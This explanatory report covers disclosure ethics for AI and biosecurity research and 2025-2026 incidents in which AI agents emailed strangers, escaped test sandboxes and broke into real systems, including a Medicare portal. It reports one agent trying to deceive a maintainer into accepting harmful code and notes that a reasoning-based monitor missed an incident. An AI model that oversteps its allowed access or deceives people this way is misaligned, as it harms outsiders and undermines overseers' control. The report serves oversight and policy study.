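The whole sequence worked in one case from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order resembles the genes of known toxins or dangerous microbes. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft tested whether this software would still recognise harmful proteins after AI design tools had altered them, and found that it often did not.

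They and their partners, who included DNA manufacturers and makers of screening software, treated the result like a serious flaw in a computer system.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | The Microsoft researchers find the weakness in computer tests and begin working confidentially with the people who can repair it. |
| 2024 | Makers of screening software develop and install improvements. |
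| December 2024 | The team posts a preprint on the process and its general results. This is the first public release. |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the peer-reviewed paper. Researchers can apply for the sensitive data and code. |

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested four screening tools on more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins. After repairs, the tools caught an average of about 97% of the versions that the researchers judged most likely to work.

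That leaves about 3%, so the paper made public a weakness that the repairs had reduced but not removed. The figure also rests on computer predictions. The team did not make the altered proteins, which was safer but means nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Better software also doesn't help with companies that don't screen their orders.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, controls access to the withheld material. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and its biosecurity experts review the request. The team sorted the material into tiers by how dangerous it was, so an applicant may get only some of it. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes secrecy terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this. Under the arrangement, IBBIS can relax the restrictions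 if the danger fades, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue.

IBBIS provides a way to pass this study's withheld details to the people who need them, which was missing in the H5N1 dispute. It is more independent than Microsoft would have been, but one of its specialists co-wrote the paper, so a researcher who wants to challenge the results has to apply to an organisation that helped to produce them.

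The team also had advantages that chatbot researchers lack. Few companies make screening software, so the researchers could bring the main ones into the project before anyone else heard of it. Each company could also install a fix without retraining a large AI model.

### RAND's procedure for biosecurity findings

Later the same month, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, posted *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a procedure for deciding such cases in advance. They wrote it for RAND's own biosecurity centre, which studies subjects such as AI in biology. The paper had not been peer reviewed. They drew the procedure's questions from published work and advice from RAND experts, then tried them in a tabletop exercise and on existing projects.

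The procedure follows a project from proposal to publication:

1. Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a form that usually takes less than half an hour. It asks whether the project is likely to create an information hazard, who could exploit it, how bad the harm could be and what good the information might do.
2. The centre's leaders decide whether the project may start and what precautions it needs.
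3. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the team fills in a longer form. By then it should know more about what the work may produce.
4. At the end, before publication, the team completes both forms again. The leaders compare the answers with the earlier ones and look for hazards that nobody expected.
5. The leaders and the lead researcher settle whether and how to release the results.

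The team uses the second form to turn some of the answers into a rating. It scores likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5 on several questions, averages each set of scores and converts the averages with a standard form. It then looks up the two results in a grid of 25 squares.

| Risk group | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| Low | Carry on as planned |
| Intermediate | Continue, but publish without the hazardous parts, such as the method or sensitive data |
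| High | Continue, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls in the intermediate group, for example.

Atanda and colleagues warn that such a grid handles rare disasters badly, because it can put a probability of 0.01% in the same row as one of 1%. For an event that would kill a million people, those probabilities mean 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. Averaging can also hide a serious danger. A team that answers 1, 1, 1 and 5 gets an average likelihood of 2, although it rated one danger as almost certain. The leaders are therefore supposed to read the written answers as well and treat the grid as only one view of the risk.

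The Center checks a project before the work begins and again before anyone outside can read the result, which is better timing than in almost any earlier case. The weak point is that insiders make the decisions. In difficult cases the leaders may convene a review board of internal and outside experts, but the board only advises them and "all decisions remain internal to the Center", so leaders who want publicity for a striking result could overrule it. The lead researcher also makes the first judgement, and can move a project through the process quickly by answering that it will create no information hazard.

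### Failure-First's score from 0 to 12

A small group without RAND's staff might prefer Failure-First's shorter test, which rates a finding from 0 to 3 on each of four questions and adds up the scores. Failure-First's report applies the test to several of the project's own findings, including two that would not directly help an attacker.

The first is that software that judges chatbot replies by looking for keywords is unreliable. On 1,989 replies, its verdicts matched a language model's barely more often than they would by chance. The second is an abstract claim that an AI-controlled robot cannot be fully capable, certifiably safe and open to inspection at once.

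| Question | Unreliable classifiers | Impossibility claim |
|---|---|---|
| How much practical detail would an attacker get? | 0 | 0 |
| How easily could a non-expert repeat the attack? | 0 | 0 |
| How many systems in use are affected? | 2 | 3 |
| How far are defences lacking? | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 6 |

The project should publish a finding in full if its total score is 3 or less, withhold practical details if the score is 4 to 6, and warn developers and regulators before publishing if it is 7 to 9. It should not publish anything that scores 10 or more.

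The project published the finding about classifiers, in line with its score. Under the scoring system, the impossibility claim should have been restricted, but the project published it too, reasoning that it contained no attack for anyone to use. This was sensible, and it shows a flaw in the scoring. Adding the four answers lets a high score on one question make up for a zero on another, even when the zero means that there is nothing to misuse. An attack that an expert could reproduce, with a narrow target and a partial defence, can therefore get the same score of 6 as the impossibility claim.

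The report acknowledges that nobody has validated the tool outside the project, measured whether two people would give the same scores, or checked whether findings with high scores do more harm. Failure-First is also inconsistent in its scores and criteria. Elsewhere it gives the finding about classifiers a 1, and its *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* lists five criteria, only some of which match the four in the table.

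The scoring report recommends that an independent ethics reviewer also score each finding, because researchers tend to underrate the risk of their own work. In practice, the project relies heavily on its own members for review. Another of its ethics reviews, of an experiment on the way long conversations weaken safety instructions, states that "a team member, not an independent ethics reviewer" carried it out.

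The project's dates also leave it unclear whether ethical review comes before publication. On 23 March 2026, the team ran an experiment with software that automatically generates variations of known attacks, and published a blog post about the results the same day. The first ethics report on the software has the same date, so the post may have come before it. A longer ethics analysis, dated 24 March, when the post was already public, judged it appropriate and recommended that the team document its plans before every future run. The same person wrote both ethics documents and designed the score.

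In a separate case, Failure-First accepted criticism that it had not held an ethics review before taking in an outside collection of attack material. The two episodes suggest that a rule requiring review before publication is hard to verify when the same few people do the research, the review and the publishing, sometimes all in one day. Neither episode proves that the project published a finding before anyone had reviewed it.

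### Delay and the defenders' need to know

The main argument against secrecy is that attackers need less information than defenders do. In its 24 March analysis, Failure-First argues that an attacker who hears that a general approach works can find the details alone, but a defender needs to know which attacks succeed, against which models and how often. If others are likely to discover a flaw anyway, withholding it mostly hurts the people who could have prepared for it.

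This is a persuasive reason to tell defenders, but not necessarily everyone else. Failure-First likewise proposes withholding working attacks while sharing the pattern behind them. It is harder to decide who counts as a defender. A private warning reaches the large developers first, while a small company that has built a product on one of their models may hear nothing until publication. But warning more people makes the information harder to contain. One of RAND's expert advisers observed that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even when officials are supposed to share it only with those who need it.

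Researchers may also refuse to wait if they distrust the process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead of accepting permanent silence, and they worry that others could sell theirs. The companies can fairly reply that a jailbreak published before the repair can do serious harm. That is a reason to delay publication for some months, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants to discuss flaws that the company has already fixed.

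There is less agreement about how long the delay should be. Failure-First suggests shortening the usual 90 days to between 45 and 60, and to between 14 and 30 for flaws that others will probably find soon, because automated tools are speeding up discovery. But it also says that developers may need months of retraining to repair a model. If both are true, a short deadline would often expire before the repair was ready, though a developer could sometimes block the attack with a temporary filter. Failure-First describes its estimates of how quickly attackers rediscover a technique as informed guesses.

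A deadline may be unsuitable for biological findings, because a method for growing a microbe still works decades later. Atanda and colleagues cite al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, whose leaders worked from articles in ordinary scientific journals and built a crude laboratory, though they never carried out the large-scale attack they had planned. Delaying those articles by 90 days would have made no difference. Managed access of the kind IBBIS provides suits such findings better, but somebody has to keep running it.

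Attacks on chatbots become outdated much faster. Failure-First found that a well-known group of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 no longer worked at all on three leading models it tested. It proposes reconsidering withheld attacks every six months and releasing those that have become harmless or public. Other researchers could then check the original claims, which they cannot do while the evidence stays private.

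## 2025 and 2026: AI agent tests that affected outsiders

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, for instance by browsing websites, writing code or sending messages. Researchers test agents to learn what they do with little supervision, and some of these tests have reached people who had no part in them. Unlike a paper about a jailbreak, which researchers can withhold, an email can't be taken back once an agent has sent it.

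### AI Village's Christmas emails

Sage, a nonprofit, launched AI Village in April 2025. It gave four agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could, and let the public watch. Sage has since changed the goal and the models many times. On 25 December 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and the agents began sending thank-you emails to well-known programmers.

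Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received one of these emails and complained angrily online. It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes AI Village's own summary, which mentions complaints from two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, and hundreds of unsolicited emails. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's public logs to reconstruct what happened. The agent emailed Pike about six minutes after finding his address.

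Anyone could follow the agents live, so the results became public as they happened, and no one could review them first. A reviewer could only have helped earlier, when Sage chose the goal and gave the agents email accounts.

The organisers had a good opportunity to reconsider on 21 November, when they published a blog post about some 300 emails that their agents had sent to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails can't have reached anyone. The post concentrated on whether the agents had told the truth, but Willison thought the real problem was letting software send unsolicited email to strangers without a human checking it first.

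Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. He admitted that the organisers "haven't really grappled with what to do about this behaviour until now" and probably should have acted when the agents first wrote to charities. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. He explained that the agents needed email accounts because the project studies real tasks such as running a shop or organising an event.

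That is a reasonable defence of the accounts, but the agents could have practised on people who had signed up to hear from them. According to AI Village's summary, the agents moved towards an opt-in system after the complaints.

One unwanted email does little harm, as Binksmith said. An ethics board might have worried more about the notice at the bottom of Pike's message, which warned that conversations with the AI system appear online by default. Anyone who replied in anger could have had their words published as part of an experiment they had never joined. The messages also named the model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the sender, so some people blamed Anthropic, which makes the model but had nothing to do with the project.

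Sage's fix depends on the agents obeying an instruction. Willison first thought it would be better to take away their email accounts, then realised that an agent with a web browser could open another account elsewhere.

### Why agent tests escape ethics review

Researchers testing an AI agent record what it wrote, which tools it used and whether it finished the task. If the agent emails a stranger, the researchers are still collecting information about the agent, so the stranger is probably not a human subject under the usual American definition. The Linux maintainers were in a similar position, although the researchers in that study had planned to contact them.

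Researchers testing an agent may not know that it will contact anyone, so if an ethics board asks who will take part, they can honestly answer "nobody". The board would learn more by asking what the agent could reach if it did something unexpected. An agent with a browser and an email account can reach almost anyone, unlike one confined to an isolated computer.

Even with a better form, many of these tests would not go before a board, because small nonprofits like Sage and companies that pay for their own research rarely have to consult one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic reports on their 2026 incidents do not mention an ethics review, either before the tests or before publication. Neither do the published accounts of AI Village or of OpenAI's access to an Australian government portal.

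### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

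Anthropic and OpenAI then searched the records of their earlier tests and found more incidents. AISI discovered an incident of its own in the same month.

| Test | When it happened | When the tester found it | When those affected heard | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, for the two organisations it could reach | 30 July |
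| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | By the time of the public report | September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Before publication, for GitHub | 4 August |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations while trying to solve hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. In the most serious breach, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

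That review missed some records. Anthropic found the fourth incident while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported finding no other case of similar or greater severity.

AISI, a government body that tests AI models before and after release, ran two hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, spread over ten runs. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs, and the other used an OpenAI model. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a real software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

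OpenAI's agent was researching public spending on medicine when it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal holds national totals on health care use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, reported that this might be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. They added that Google and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems.

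### What a reviewer could have caught

An outside reviewer would have been most likely to catch the danger in AISI's test, because its dangerous features were deliberate. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A reviewer who saw the plan again in July could have asked whether the risk was still acceptable.

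AISI could probably have let the agents download tools without letting them write to strangers. It had granted open internet access so that the agents could download the tools they needed, and it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI did have a good reason to make the exercise realistic, because criminals can use the internet and a test that forbids it may underestimate what they could do with a model. It also describes open access as common practice in such tests.

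Reading Anthropic's plan would have helped less, because it would have described a sealed environment, which both Anthropic and Irregular believed they had. Finding the error required testing the connection. A reviewer could, however, have found one problem by looking up the fictional company in one exercise, which had the same name as a real website. In four of the six runs that went wrong, the agent attacked the real company.

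The Medicare case is the hardest for advance review to catch, because looking up public spending sounds like one of the safest tasks for an agent. A board would probably have approved it in minutes. Someone watching the run had a better chance of preventing the breach, because the portal's defences had blocked the agent before it found a way around them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had earlier tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian health body.

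A board also could not approve every test individually. OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A board could instead approve a type of test and set conditions for it, such as which networks the agent may use, who monitors it and what happens if it reaches an outsider. The board would need to review the approval when the developer switched to a more capable model.

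### Telling the people affected

In the agent tests of 2025 and 2026, the more serious failure was often disclosing too late, rather than publishing too soon as earlier studies had. People whose systems an agent had entered went weeks or months without knowing it.

There were delays both in noticing incidents and in disclosing them. Anthropic took nearly three months or longer to notice its April incidents, but told the organisations it could reach within three days of finding the incidents. OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach within 54 days, then waited at least another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Better monitoring would shorten only the delay in noticing incidents.

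The affected organisations depended on the testers to warn them. Neither of the two that Anthropic reached in July had detected the intrusion. The Australian government had not detected the intrusion into its systems either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

A developer should warn the people affected before any ethics review is complete. They may need to close a security hole, change passwords or check whether anyone else got in, and they can't start until they know. Reviewers ask whether the test was justified and what researchers should do differently, and those questions can wait a few weeks. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the weakness on 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, the agency could have started a month earlier.

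One objection to early warnings is that they may be wrong, as Anthropic's experience shows. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as intended), and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, after more thorough tests, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic acknowledged that it should have avoided such strong claims, and said its first analysis had been limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly.

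This is a good argument for caution in the public explanation, but a warning to an affected organisation does not need to explain why the model acted as it did. It can state which system the agent entered, when, and what it appears to have taken, with anything uncertain marked. A company that receives a mistaken warning loses some time checking its systems, which is usually less harmful than leaving a real intrusion undiscovered.

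Under coordinated disclosure, the affected organisation learns of a problem privately and at once, and the public learns of it later. This practice already addresses any worry that disclosure will alert attackers to an unfixed vulnerability.

OpenAI's warning also took time to reach people who could act on it. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and staff first saw it in a routine check on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Information Age, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reported that nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials knew. Government staff meanwhile worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The public heard on 24 September, 97 days after the breach and two weeks after OpenAI's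 email.

It can be even harder to reach people whose details an affected organisation may hold. Anthropic's July post describes notices to the three organisations, to Irregular and to an online software library that one model had misused. If the database contained personal details, the company that held it would normally have to tell the people concerned. An ethics board would ask about these people, because it makes little difference to them whether a tester or a criminal copied their records.

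OpenAI now accepts most of this argument. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun notifying affected parties immediately and updating them regularly. OpenAI was also reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025, so more late warnings may follow.

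### Changes to how developers run tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that models had reached the internet. It restarted the internal ones after adding protections, and allowed outside partners to resume once they had committed to new practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it expects of them:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
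- The partner checks that the exercise has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look for one outside the permitted area.
- The prompt says which systems are in scope and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is safer than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
- A monitor follows the run as it happens, alerts a human if the agent exceeds its scope, and ends the exercise.

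These rules protect bystanders directly, but some do so better than others. Anthropic later reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. The model Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly continued when they made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An instruction may therefore restrain one model but not another, while cutting the internet connection does not depend on the model's judgement.

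Anthropic also tested its monitors on the old transcripts. The new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's stated reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified everything as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. Monitors used to protect outsiders should not rely on an agent's own account of whether its environment is simulated.

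Anthropic's new rules for testers cover organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards, but not customers who use the ordinary public versions. AI Village's agents ran on publicly available models, so a similar project could still send strangers hundreds of emails without breaking them.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and the model often acts as an agent while it learns. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

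For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused the same kind of training on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying it would hold its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Despite the August improvements, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause on training and tool use for its most capable models. It also held back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

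OpenAI now requires Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before the company uses it more widely internally. OpenAI also says it monitors everything Astra does, including its written reasoning. The evaluation would come too late to prevent a breach like the Medicare one, which happened during internal training and evaluation. The monitoring could help if someone acts on an alert before the agent breaks into a system.

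### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs could continue. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long prepared them for nuclear plants and aircraft. The requirement would be much closer to advance review than anything the companies had in July, because a run could not continue without a safety case.

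Whether a safety case protected bystanders would depend on what the developer had to prove. A developer could write a convincing case about the risk of model theft and leave out the people an agent might contact. The case could also rest on a false premise. In early July, Anthropic could have argued sincerely that its hacking exercises were harmless because they had no internet access, and a reader with only the document would have had no reason to object.

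An independent evaluator working inside the company could check such a premise. The same month, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work within AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator would have had a real chance of finding Anthropic's mistake if they could inspect the network settings before a test, but would have been as late as the conference reviewers if they could only comment on finished reports.

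Anthropic has already given METR similar access to investigate its past incidents. Their agreement ran for an initial eight weeks and covered transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, as well as employees who were allowed to share confidential information. An investigation like this is much stronger than a company's own report, but it begins after the harm. AISI also planned an independent review by METR. AISI quickly published its own account of the incident but declined interview requests from Scientific American.

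| Change | Status by December 2026 | Protection for bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations | Carried out, and over by 31 August | Complete for those tests while it lasted |
| Anthropic's rules for outside testers | In force by 31 August | Direct, but only in tests of unreleased models with reduced safeguards |
| Anthropic's pause in higher-risk training | Carried out; mostly over by 31 August | Temporary, with better monitoring afterwards |
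| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Carried out in August | Temporary; another agent got out in September |
| OpenAI's immediate notice to those affected | In place, according to Kwon in October | Limits the damage after a breach |
| Safety cases before training continues | Proposed; no confirmed requirement | Depends on whether the case must cover outsiders |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Pledged; no confirmed start | Depends on whether they can inspect and stop a test |

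AISI plans changes similar to Anthropic's. It said it would require a positive reason for internet access, monitor tests as they run, and assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

All these measures depend on the testers, who can relax any that slow the work too much. A legal duty to report would be harder to drop. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Information Age reported on 1 December that the Medicare case had strengthened the government's plans for an AI safety law in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Reuters that governments should first consider enforcing the laws they have, including those that make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission.
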